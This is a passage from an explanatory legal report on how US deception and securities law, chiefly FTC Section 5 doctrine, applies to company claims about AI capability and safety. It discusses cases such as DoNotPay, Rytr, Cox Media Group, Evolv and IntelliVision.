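# How US consumer-protection and securities law treats deceptive claims about AI capability and safety

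## What makes a claim about a product deceptive in US law?

US law on deceptive advertising and securities fraud covers what companies tell the public about artificial intelligence (AI), just as it covers what they say about other products. Two federal agencies lead enforcement: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors. In recent years both have used statutes far older than the technology to bring cases over AI washing, which means overstating whether, how or how well a product or business uses AI. The same statutes may also apply to a company that calls an AI model safe or says the model shares its users' values, though courts have considered such statements much less often.

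Claims about an AI system come in four kinds, and each needs different evidence. A company that sells a chatbot for legal work could make all four. If it advertises that the chatbot can draft a contract as well as a lawyer, it makes a capability claim, which is about what the system can do. A buyer could check this by giving the chatbot and a lawyer the same contract to draft. If the company adds that the chatbot will not give advice that costs a client money, it makes a safety claim, which is that the system will never or seldom cause some harm. Checking it requires evidence of how often the harm happens in use. "Our lawyers checked 5,000 answers before release" is a process claim, which is about what the company itself did or will do and has to be checked against the company's records. "The chatbot always puts the client first" is an alignment claim, which is about the goals or values the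 system pursues. This kind is the hardest to check, because good answers are consistent with more than one account of what the system is pursuing.

### The FTC's three-part test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce unlawful. Under the Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The Act does not define deception. The FTC (1983) defined it in its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to a House committee that drew together principles from decades of decisions. Two commissioners dissented, but the FTC (2025) still gives that definition in the current overview of its powers.

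Under the FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

Intent is not an element of deception, so the FTC need not prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, and a claim made by honest mistake can be deceptive. Some securities fraud claims, by contrast, require scienter, meaning intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. Proof of intent still helps the FTC, because the agency presumes that a reading of an advertisement is reasonable if the company intended it, and infers that an implied claim is material if the company meant to make it. The agency also need not find a customer whom the advertisement fooled, and Fair (2019), in an outline of FTC advertising law, notes that it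 need not prove actual injury.

The reasonable-consumer standard protects advertisers from far-fetched readings. In a 1963 decision, the FTC observed that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that a baker who uses the name is not legally deceiving them. A reading can be reasonable even if most people do not share it, and an advertisement is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC judges advertising aimed at a particular group by its effect on an ordinary member of that group, such as a terminally ill person reading about a cure or a doctor reading a drug advertisement with a doctor's knowledge. The same sentence about an AI model could therefore be harmless in a brochure for engineers and deceptive on a page that teenagers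 read before downloading an app.

Materiality is often the easiest element for the agency to prove. It presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that companies do not pay to advertise claims that don't matter to buyers. It also presumes that claims and omissions are material if they significantly involve health or safety, and it may do the same for those about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, efficacy or cost. A company can rebut these presumptions with evidence. In a 1972 case against the tire maker Firestone, the Commission wrote that it had required "scrupulous accuracy" in claims about safety. If the agency challenges a company's claim that its product is safe, the company will probably have to win on one of the other two elements.

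### What an advertisement implies and what it leaves out

The words of an express claim determine its meaning. To identify implied claims, the FTC looks at the net impression, which is the message reasonable consumers take from the advertisement as a whole. For example, the label of the mouthwash Listerine once carried the phrase "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly above a line that mentioned colds and sore throats. The FTC found in 1975 that the maker had implied that Listerine prevents colds by placing the two together, although neither contains that claim.

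The Commission can often work out such a meaning by reading the advertisement. In less obvious cases it needs outside evidence, such as consumer surveys or expert opinion, and its case can fail without it. The Commission once dismissed a complaint against a seller of unmarked craft goods in Alaska because its own lawyers had not shown that buyers thought the goods were handmade by Native people.

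Disclaimers help only if they change the net impression. According to the FTC, accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Nor does honest package labeling excuse dishonest advertising. Listerine's advertisements carried a stock statement that the product was not an absolute preventive, but then promised fewer colds, and the FTC held that the statement corrected nothing. An AI company may have the same problem if it promises expert answers in its advertising and prints a small notice under the chat window that the system can make mistakes.

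An omission is deceptive when consumers need the missing fact to correct a false belief created by the company's words or by the sale itself. Anyone who offers a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so silence about a defect that makes it unfit can be deceptive even if everything the seller says is true. But sellers have no general duty to tell buyers everything useful, and the FTC has said explicitly that an omission may be lawful even if the information would have benefited consumers. AI developers know a good deal about their models' failures that they do not publish. Under this test, their silence becomes a problem mainly when the unpublished facts contradict their own statements or buyers' ordinary expectations.

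### How much evidence a company needs

The FTC can win without showing that a claim is false. In a second policy statement, the FTC (1984) reaffirmed the substantiation requirement, under which advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. The reasoning is that anyone who makes a factual claim about a product also implies that they have grounds for it, and if they have none, that implied statement is untrue. The agency can therefore argue either that the claim was false or that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made it. The second argument may be much easier to make about a new technology, since the agency does not have to establish how well the product works.

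How much evidence counts as a reasonable basis depends on what lawyers call the Pfizer factors, after a 1972 Commission decision involving the drug company. They are:

- the type of product;
- the type of claim;
- the consequences if the claim is false;
- the benefits if it is true;
- the cost or difficulty of developing the evidence;
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable.

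The factors can conflict. A claim whose failure could injure someone calls for more evidence, while very expensive testing, or a large benefit from getting true information to buyers, can justify less. The expert factor works best in fields such as cardiology, where specialists broadly agree on what a good test looks like. AI safety researchers only partly agree on this.

An advertiser that says "tests prove" takes on a heavier burden, because it must have at least the level of proof it advertises. In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, Judge Srinivasan (2015), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., distinguished efficacy claims from establishment claims. An efficacy claim suggests only that a product works, and the Pfizer factors determine how much evidence the advertiser needs. An establishment claim suggests that science has shown the product to work. An advertiser making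 an establishment claim must have the particular kind of evidence it names or, if it uses a looser phrase such as "medically proven", enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community.

By 2010, the pomegranate juice company POM Wonderful, its owners and a sister company had spent more than $35 million on medical research, and POM advertised the results. In one study, ten patients with narrowed arteries drank concentrated juice every day for a year while nine others drank none, and a measure of plaque in the drinkers' arteries fell by up to 30 percent. Two larger randomized trials, with 73 and 289 patients, later found no statistically significant difference between juice and placebo on that measure. POM kept advertising the 30 percent figure, including in a $1 million campaign in 2008 and 2009, and did not mention the larger trials.

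The Commission found that 36 of POM's advertisements and promotional items made false or misleading claims, and that 34 of them made establishment claims. Some described the research as "promising", "initial" or "preliminary". The Commission held that such adjectives did not alter the net impression, but said that a plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have. The appeals court upheld the finding of liability. It agreed that POM needed a randomized, controlled human trial before claiming that its products treat or prevent a disease, but found that the FTC had not adequately justified requiring at least two.

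The decision is relevant to process claims about AI, such as a company's statement that outside experts tested its model. That statement is true if the tests took place, and as Srinivasan noted, not every reference to a study is an establishment claim. But if reasonable buyers take it to mean that the tests showed the model to be safe, the company is also making that larger claim and needs results that would persuade specialists. Publishing the good results while withholding the bad ones would closely resemble what POM did.

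A company must also have its evidence before it publishes a claim. A developer that announced a specific, measurable safety result and ran the tests afterwards would have broken this rule even if the tests supported the claim. The FTC considers later evidence only when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether the earlier evidence was as weak as it seemed, and how broad an order should be. Although the violation remains, the agency has said that a complaint is often inappropriate if the later evidence proves the claim true.

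### Puffery

Sellers don't need evidence for puffery, which is praise too general or subjective for a reasonable person to rely on. The FTC generally does not pursue it, and courts apply the same idea under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that lets companies sue competitors over false advertising. In one such case, the federal appeals court for the western states contrasted a "general, subjective claim", which is puffery, with a statement about "specific or absolute characteristics" (Ninth Circuit, 2010).

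Hydro-Blok advertised its bathroom building materials as "the easiest, quickest and most user-friendly way" to build a waterproof shower. When its competitor wedi Corp. sued, the Ninth Circuit held that the slogan was puffery, which the law permits. Jay Norris, which sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle", argued that nobody takes such a phrase literally. In 1978 the Commission accepted that people use the word "miracle" loosely, but it found that the phrase would make consumers more likely to believe the grossly exaggerated claims around it. "Miracle" is at least as vague as "easiest", so the outcome depended on the surrounding claims and not on vagueness alone.

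A claim can be deceptive even if the company calls it an opinion. The FTC treats an opinion as actionable if the speaker does not honestly hold it, if it misrepresents its basis, or if listeners reasonably take it as a statement of fact. The agency generally treats expert opinion as a statement of fact, because consumers are entitled to rely on experts. The words "we believe" may therefore give little protection to an AI developer that writes "we believe this model is safe", because the developer built the model and few readers could examine it themselves.

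### Who can sue and what they can win

The FTC can bring a deception case by filing an administrative complaint or by suing in federal district court. An administrative law judge hears the complaint first, the commissioners decide any appeal, and the company can then challenge their decision in a federal appeals court. If the FTC wins, it issues a cease-and-desist order. In district court, the FTC can seek an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act.

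From the late 1970s, the FTC also used Section 13(b) to recover money for consumers. In fiscal year 2019 alone, its federal court cases produced $723.2 million in refunds and forfeited profits. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). Scott Tucker's companies had made more than 5 million payday loans on terms that misled many borrowers. A borrower who expected to repay $390 on a $300 loan could end up paying $975 unless they noticed the fine print and opted out of automatic renewal. A district court had ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. Justice Breyer wrote for a unanimous court that Section 13(b) mentions only injunctions, which restrain future conduct, and does not authorize refunds for past conduct.

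The FTC can still get refunds, but more slowly. It must first obtain a final cease-and-desist order through an administrative process begun within three years of the violation, and then sue under Section 19 of the Act within one year of the final order. It must also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An honest mistake may therefore spare a company from paying refunds, even though it is no defense to a charge of deception. If the company broke one of the FTC's formal trade regulation rules, the FTC can sue for consumers' losses whatever the company knew. *AMG* also does not prevent companies from agreeing to pay as part of a settlement.

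A first deception under Section 5 generally carries no civil penalty unless the company also knowingly violated a rule or knew that the FTC had already condemned the same practice in a contested case. A company that breaks a final FTC order faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. If the company keeps disobeying the order, each day counts as a separate violation.

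State attorneys general enforce state laws against deceptive practices, and many of these laws closely follow the FTC Act. The remedies vary but commonly include injunctions, restitution and civil penalties. *AMG* does not limit them, because the Supreme Court was interpreting a federal statute. A state can therefore ask for money at the outset in cases where the FTC could ask a court only for an injunction. Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2026.

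Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the FTC Act. Many state statutes let consumers sue for damages, and some add multiplied damages or lawyers' fees. Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act if a false statement has injured them or is likely to. Businesses can also sue under some state laws; the Ninth Circuit (2021) recorded that wedi sued Hydro-Blok under both the Lanham Act and Washington's Consumer Protection Act. Private suits can depend on technical claims. In April 2026 the same court revived a case against Target over cotton sheets with "800 Thread Count" on the packaging, which the plaintiff argued was physically impossible for cotton. Bond and Butler (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoys Itself While Narrowing When Literal Falsity Might Be a Defense*, concluded from the case that consumers' ignorance of such technical matters is not necessarily a sound defense for the seller. This is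 relevant to AI products because most of their buyers know little about language models.

### Why a settlement is weaker authority than a judgment

A company can settle with the FTC by signing a consent agreement. It accepts an order and gives up its right to judicial review, but it does not have to admit liability. The FTC normally takes public comment on the agreement for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. Once the order is final, breaching it exposes the company to the same penalties as breaching a contested order.

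A consent order is a much weaker guide to the law for other companies. No judge has decided what the advertisement meant, whether the evidence was adequate or whether the FTC's theory fits the statute. The complaint records only what the commissioners had "reason to believe", which is the threshold for starting a case, and a company may settle because a defense would cost more than the order. Under Section 5, when the FTC wins a contested administrative case, it can seek civil penalties from any other company that later engages in the same practice with actual knowledge that it is unlawful. Section 5 has expressly excluded consent orders from that power since 1994.

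POM's case gives some idea of what a company can change by contesting an FTC order in court. If POM had settled on the FTC's terms, the requirement for two clinical trials would have stood, and other food companies would have had to guess whether it was lawful. Yet the court left most of the order in place. Judges treat the Commission's factual findings as conclusive if substantial evidence supports them, so a settlement may predict fairly well what the agency could have won. It predicts less reliably what later commissioners will want, because they can reopen a final order and set it aside if they conclude that changed conditions or the public interest require it. A settlement also leaves no court opinion to cite.

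## What did the FTC warn AI companies about, and whom did it charge?

The FTC began with advice. In February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, Michael Atleson (2023), in *Keep your AI claims in check*, warned advertisers that false or unsupported claims about how well a product works are the agency's "bread and butter". Atleson was an attorney in the FTC's Division of Advertising Practices and was writing on the agency's blog for businesses. A staff post of this kind does not bind anyone, but it tells companies what the agency's lawyers are looking for. Atleson put four questions to anyone advertising an AI product:

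- Are you exaggerating what it can do? A performance claim is deceptive if it lacks scientific support, or if it holds only for certain users or under certain conditions.
- Are you promising that it does something better than a product without AI? That comparison needs proof, and a company that cannot get the proof should not make the claim.
- Are you aware of the risks? A company needs to know the reasonably foreseeable ones before it sells the product. It cannot simply blame an outside developer, or plead that the technology is a black box.
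- Does the product use AI at all? Using an AI tool during development does not put AI in the product, and the FTC's technologists can look inside to check.

Most of this applies the substantiation rule to a new kind of product. The question about risks goes further, because it concerns what a company should know before a sale, regardless of its advertising. The law firm Cooley concluded in *FTC Warns to Keep Your AI Claims in Check* that the FTC would not excuse the term "artificial intelligence" as puffery where it implied better performance. Cooley also thought it was unclear what evidence would justify the label "AI-powered", since Atleson had called "artificial intelligence" an ambiguous term.

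In March 2023, FTC staff published another post, *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones*, which distinguished the "fake AI problem", meaning inflated claims about AI, from the use of AI to create or spread deception. According to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Cautions Against Use of AI Designed to Deceive*, the staff warned that a company could be liable for making or selling a tool effectively designed to deceive, even if deception is not its intended or only purpose. In May, Atleson's *The Luring Test* discussed companies that might use generative AI to persuade people and change their behavior.

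The FTC took these posts down in March 2025, when it removed more than 300 posts from its business blog under chairman Andrew Ferguson. According to Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration*, the blog then held nothing dated between December 21, 2020 and March 7, 2025, a gap that covers all three posts. One FTC source complained that the agency was erasing its record of what it expected companies to do. In August 2025, the agency also removed "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI", an October 2023 post on its technology blog, and a later post on the risk of consumer harm, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. The removals did not change the law, because the advice about claims rested on Section 5 and the policy statements of the 1980s, which the FTC still applies.

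### Operation AI Comply

On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Its chair at the time, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The agency had already brought a few cases involving AI claims, including one against CRI Genetics, which allegedly misled customers about the accuracy of its DNA reports and claimed to match genes with an AI algorithm.

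The five cases involved different kinds of conduct. DoNotPay allegedly overstated what its AI could do. Rytr allegedly sold an AI tool that other people could use to deceive. Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine sold money-making schemes and mentioned AI in the sales pitch. FTC staff called these "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*.

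### Money-making schemes that mentioned AI

Ascend Ecom charged customers tens of thousands of dollars to open a store on a platform such as Amazon or Walmart, and required them to spend tens of thousands more on stock. It said its "cutting edge" AI tools would help them earn a five-figure monthly income by the second year. The FTC alleged that almost no customers made the promised gains and that the scheme took at least $25 million. Ascend also allegedly threatened to withhold its "guaranteed buyback" from customers who left bad reviews.

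Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training for almost $2,000 and ready-made online stores for as much as $35,000. It urged people to start a million-dollar business with the "power of artificial intelligence" and claimed in social media ads that clients could make $10,000 a month. The FTC said the company had no evidence for that figure.

The FTC had sued FBA Machine in June 2024, three months before the sweep. Its owner, Bratislav Rozenfeld, first ran the business as Passive Scaling and changed the name in 2023, after customers asked for refunds and filed lawsuits. Under the new name, the company promised "AI-powered" tools to help price products and maximize profits, and its sales agents told customers that the investment was "risk-free". The FTC said the business cost consumers more than $15.9 million.

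In all three cases, a federal court temporarily halted the business and placed it under a receiver. Rozenfeld later settled. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the proposed settlement permanently bans Rozenfeld and the company from selling business opportunities. The settlement also includes a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended because the defendants could not afford to pay it in full.

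The talk of AI may have made these promises more believable, but the FTC could have brought the same cases without it. The main question was whether buyers earned the promised money, which the agency can determine from sales records without testing the software. Developers can therefore learn little from these cases about how the agency would judge a claim about a model.

The FTC also has a stronger legal basis for seeking refunds in cases of this type. Perkins Coie's *With Operation AI Comply, the FTC Steps Up AI Enforcement* notes that the agency charged Ecommerce Empire Builders under both the Business Opportunity Rule and the FTC Act. The rule requires sellers of business opportunities to make certain disclosures and have support for their earnings claims. It is one of the FTC's formal trade regulation rules, and no comparable rule covers claims about what an AI system can do.

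### DoNotPay and the "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot that helped people with consumer and legal problems. A general membership cost $36 every two months, and a small-business plan cost $49.99 a month. The FTC's *Complaint* reproduces advertisements from the company's website, two app stores and social media. DoNotPay called its product "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it could sue anyone at the press of a button. It promised "ironclad" demand letters and "perfectly valid" legal documents, including leases, prenuptial agreements and custody agreements. Its chief executive spoke of replacing the $200 billion legal industry with AI.

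The website also displayed a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that compared the robot lawyer favorably with human lawyers. A high-school student had written it in an opinion piece for a section of the newspaper's website where young people publish their work.

Customers got something much more modest. Someone who wanted to sue for assault had to describe the incident in a short phrase. The chatbot then invited further questions or concerns, but it answered anything the customer typed with the same irrelevant message about saving their personal details. Finally, it produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court judgment could be costly. DoNotPay had advertised the feature by telling customers that it was easier to have its "expertise" on their side than to sue alone.

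DoNotPay's service ran on a language-processing model, chatbot software and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that nobody had trained any of this technology on a comprehensive and current body of US law, or on applying the law to facts. DoNotPay had not tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of most of those features' output, and it had not hired or retained lawyers to do so. Subscribers complained that the service failed to ask for relevant information, missed important legal issues and produced documents they could not use.

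The main charge depended on this missing evidence. In its first count, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay's claim to operate like a human lawyer was false or misleading, or was unsubstantiated when the company made it. The complaint does not estimate how often the letters failed or compare them with a lawyer's. In its January 2025 reply to public comments, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), the FTC described the human-lawyer claim simply as "unsubstantiated".

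The FTC used the stronger words "false or misleading" for two narrower claims. DoNotPay had said it could check a small business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law using only the customer's email address. It had also advertised features, such as generating a residential lease, that a general membership did not include at the time. The FTC could check both claims by looking at the product, without asking an expert to judge the quality of legal work.

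DoNotPay had already promised the State Bar of California that it would change its advertising. The bar opened an investigation in November 2021, and two months later the chief executive said the company would stop using the phrase "world's first robot lawyer". In June 2023, on the day the bar sent a cease-and-desist notice, the company said it had removed the phrase and the "sue anyone" claim from its website. The FTC still found such advertising on TikTok that August and in the Apple and Google app stores that November. This history would have made it harder for DoNotPay to claim an honest mistake if the FTC had sued for refunds.

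### What the DoNotPay order requires

DoNotPay settled for $193,000 without admitting or denying the allegations. After receiving five public comments, the FTC voted 5–0 on January 16, 2025 to make the order final. The FTC's *Decision and Order* lasts 20 years and covers any internet-based professional service the company offers, including accounting, translation, teaching and medical services.

Under the order, DoNotPay may claim that a product works like a human lawyer, or make any other claim about how well it performs, only if the claim is not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for it. That evidence must come from tests, studies or similar work that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The company must consider the evidence as a whole, including unfavorable results. For five years after it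 last makes a claim, it must also keep any test results and customer complaints that cast doubt on that claim.

The order also bars DoNotPay from misrepresenting its ability to check a website or other document for legal violations, how much customers will save in legal fees, or which features come with a subscription.

DoNotPay also had to send an FTC-written email to customers who first subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company used it to inform them that, according to the agency, DoNotPay lacked sufficient proof that its service operates like a human lawyer when it writes demand letters and starts small-claims cases, and that DoNotPay had agreed to change its advertising. The email did not include advice to have a lawyer check leases or contracts already made with the service, although such a document could cost a customer far more than the subscription.

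Two advocacy groups wanted a stricter order against DoNotPay. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for clear disclaimers about possible errors in the legal advice and an explanation of how the AI works. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for independent audits before release and throughout the product's life. The FTC declined, saying a ban on unsupported claims was enough to address the company's conduct.

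The order shows a limit of deception law, since it requires DoNotPay to test a product before making claims about how well it works, but not before selling it. A company that accurately advertises a modest drafting aid needs much less evidence than one that says its product performs like a lawyer. Language models have improved greatly since DoNotPay made these claims, and a company whose product matches lawyers at some task can say so once it has good evidence.

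Commissioners from both parties supported the case. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, which Khan joined, argued that consumers can benefit from AI only if they can trust companies' claims about its capabilities. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, was "happy to vote" for the complaint, which he said held AI companies to the same standards of honesty as any other industry. He added that Congress had not given the FTC power to regulate AI as such. He doubted that aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly would benefit the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised a less capable one.

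### Why the FTC charged Rytr and then reversed itself

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could produce 43 kinds of text, such as emails, blog posts and product descriptions. In April 2021 it added testimonials and reviews. Subscribers could generate an unlimited number of these for $29 a month. In its *Complaint*, the FTC objected that the product wrote convincing reviews full of details the user had never supplied. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and received a review in which a delighted owner said their dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. The FTC did not accuse Rytr of exaggerating what the product could do.

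The FTC counted 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in one month, and another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

The FTC charged Rytr with giving its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, an old legal theory that makes a supplier responsible for deception by its customers. This charge resembled the staff's March 2023 warning about tools that are effectively designed to deceive. The FTC also charged that the service was an unfair practice because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews that would mislead shoppers and take sales from honest competitors. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews. The commissioners voted 3–2 for the complaint, with Holyoak and Ferguson dissenting, and made the order final in December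 2024 with the same two dissenting.

The dissenters thought the FTC was punishing Rytr for what customers might do with its tool. They pointed out that a customer could use Rytr to draft an honest review, and that the FTC had not alleged that anyone posted a draft online, according to Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum*. Ferguson argued that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. A passage from the dissents in the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) adds that the risk of an investigation alone can force some businesses to yield. Rytr had earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023, so a long lawsuit could have used up much of its income.

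The change of administration turned the dissent into the agency's position. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025 the two remaining commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, voted 2–0 to cancel the Rytr order.

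They gave legal reasons as well as political ones. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they described three situations in which a supplier can be liable for its customers' deception:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

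The commissioners found that the complaint fit none of them. It did not allege that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing material, and it acknowledged that the tool could help an honest customer write a first draft. It also did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that subscribers were using the reviews to deceive anyone. The commissioners also thought the unfairness charge failed, because the FTC had not shown that substantial injury was likely or that it outweighed the tool's benefits.

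The point about knowledge is the most debatable. A person who generates 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches in a month is probably not describing personal experience, and Rytr's own records showed how heavily some subscribers used the feature. But the FTC did not allege that anyone at Rytr had noticed and understood this pattern, nor did it identify any false review that had reached a shopper. A complaint with those facts would be much harder to dismiss, even under the commissioners' account of the law.

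No court has ruled on either view of the case. Rytr consented to the cancellation, so no opposing party argued for keeping the order.

### Air AI and Cox Media Group

When the FTC announced the Rytr reversal, it promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do. It cited DoNotPay as an example in the order itself.

Air AI marketed conversational AI and related business opportunities to entrepreneurs and small companies. According to DiResta, the FTC charged Air AI, five related companies and their owners with misleading buyers about how much they would earn and whether they could get refunds. The agency also alleged that they made unsupported claims about how well the offerings performed. The proposed settlement would ban them from selling business opportunities and impose an $18 million judgment. The case resembles FBA Machine more than DoNotPay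 because much of it concerns earnings and refunds.

The case against Cox Media Group, a Georgia media and marketing company, was about an AI capability that allegedly did not exist. Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold advertisers a service called "Active Listening". According to the FTC, they claimed that it used AI to detect relevant conversations through people's smart devices and show those people local advertisements, and that those people had opted in. The agency alleged that the service did not listen to conversations or use voice data at all. According to DiResta, the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup.

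The FTC announced the settlements in May 2026. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. The total of $930,000 is nearly five times what DoNotPay paid. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* reports that the agency issued the final 20-year orders on August 26, 2026, after another 2–0 vote.

In the DoNotPay case, a chatbot did produce documents, and the dispute was about their quality. With Active Listening, the FTC could show that the claim was false by finding out what the firms delivered. Atleson's question about whether a product uses AI at all was meant to identify cases like this. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026), the FTC said the companies would still have broken the law if the service had worked as advertised.

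### Which kinds of case survived the change of administration

DiResta describes the FTC's policy since 2025 as a "dual approach" in which it does less to restrict AI tools but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. The cases support that description. The DoNotPay order remains in force, and the FTC under Ferguson finalized an order against Workado over the claimed accuracy of its AI-text detector. The agency has also continued to pursue Cox over invented capabilities, and FBA Machine and Air AI over inflated earnings claims. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement that would apply deception law to companies that secretly steer their systems away from accurate answers.

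The current FTC has rejected the theory behind the Rytr case and will not treat an AI product as unlawful merely because customers could use it to deceive people. It still accepts that a supplier can be liable if the supplier knows or should know that customers will do so. The staff's March 2023 warning about tools whose purpose is only partly deceptive now has little force, because the commissioners consider it "plainly wrong" to call a product inherently deceptive if it has a legitimate use that helps consumers.

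These priorities could change again. The Commission had only two of its five seats filled when it voted on Rytr and Cox. The DoNotPay vote is better evidence of what a future Commission would do, because all five seats were filled and both Democrats and Republicans voted for the order.

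## Which settled cases dealt with claims about accuracy, bias or danger?

Four other settlements from 2024 and 2025 dealt with absolute or numerical claims, whereas DoNotPay's claim was a comparison with a human lawyer. Evolv said its scanners would detect all weapons, and IntelliVision said its face recognition had "zero" bias. Workado advertised a text detector as 98 percent accurate. Pieces Technologies told hospitals that its software made a severe error less than once in 100,000 outputs.

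These cases are the closest parallels so far to a claim that an AI model is safe, because each company promised that its system would seldom or never go wrong. The FTC brought the first three, and the Texas attorney general brought the one against Pieces. None of the companies admitted wrongdoing, and no judge ruled on whether the claims were deceptive.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies makes Express, a walk-through scanner that uses electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects people carry. By November 2024, when the FTC sued, the scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items without anyone emptying their pockets, and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. Truth in Advertising reported that Evolv had earlier said Express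 created "weapons-free zones".

It is hard for a scanner to offer both reliable detection and convenience, because a more sensitive setting catches more weapons but also flags more laptops and water bottles. In October 2022, an Evolv Express scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker used to stab a student. Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. Ferguson summarized the complaint as alleging that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings and lost much of its advantage over metal detectors at higher ones. Even if one setting had come close to the advertised detection and another to the advertised convenience, neither would have provided the combination Evolv promised.

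Evolv defended its product by pointing to weapons it had caught in schools in Illinois and Kentucky, according to NBC Chicago. One Illinois district, Rockford, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. The scanners detected five knives but repeatedly raised alarms over items such as laptops. Such detections show that a scanner can find weapons, but a claim that it finds all of them also requires evidence about those it missed. A test report described by Truth in Advertising found that the Express scanner could not detect every knife at the setting tested and detected certain pistols only 92 percent of the time. The testers recommended "full-transparency" with potential customers.

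The FTC also challenged Evolv's claim that a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security was validation by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored luncheons at the center's conferences. An AI developer that pays an outside evaluator may similarly deceive people by calling the evaluation independent if the developer helped choose the tests or edited the findings, even when every published figure is correct.

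Evolv agreed to a court order, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Before making claims about weapons detection, false alarms, screening speed, labor costs or test results, the company must have the same kind of evidence that the DoNotPay order requires. The order lists "the ability to detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items" as a separate claim. To support it, Evolv would presumably have to measure missed weapons and false alarms at the same setting.

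Evolv paid no money but had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order excludes schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more, or deployed additional units more than 45 days after the first. Those schools had probably seen how well the scanners worked. Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but objected to the right to cancel, which she considered a form of refund that the FTC cannot obtain under Section 13(b). Ferguson thought the provision was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority but lawful, because it stopped future payments without returning past ones.

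### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

IntelliVision sold face recognition software to other manufacturers. Its parent company built the software into a home security system and a touch panel that residents could unlock with their faces. From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision advertised on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", which it attributed to training on millions of faces from around the world. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company also told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market, and advertised that nobody could fool the software with a photo or video.

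Public test results contradicted some of these claims. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests face recognition, in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In NIST's tests, their error rates varied by sex and region of birth. As of December 2023, the algorithms were not among the 100 best at recognizing that two images showed the same person. IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, not millions, and had used technology to create variants of those images. It had tested its defenses against being fooled by photos and videos, but not well enough to support an unqualified claim, and it had not checked whether they worked equally well for different demographic groups.

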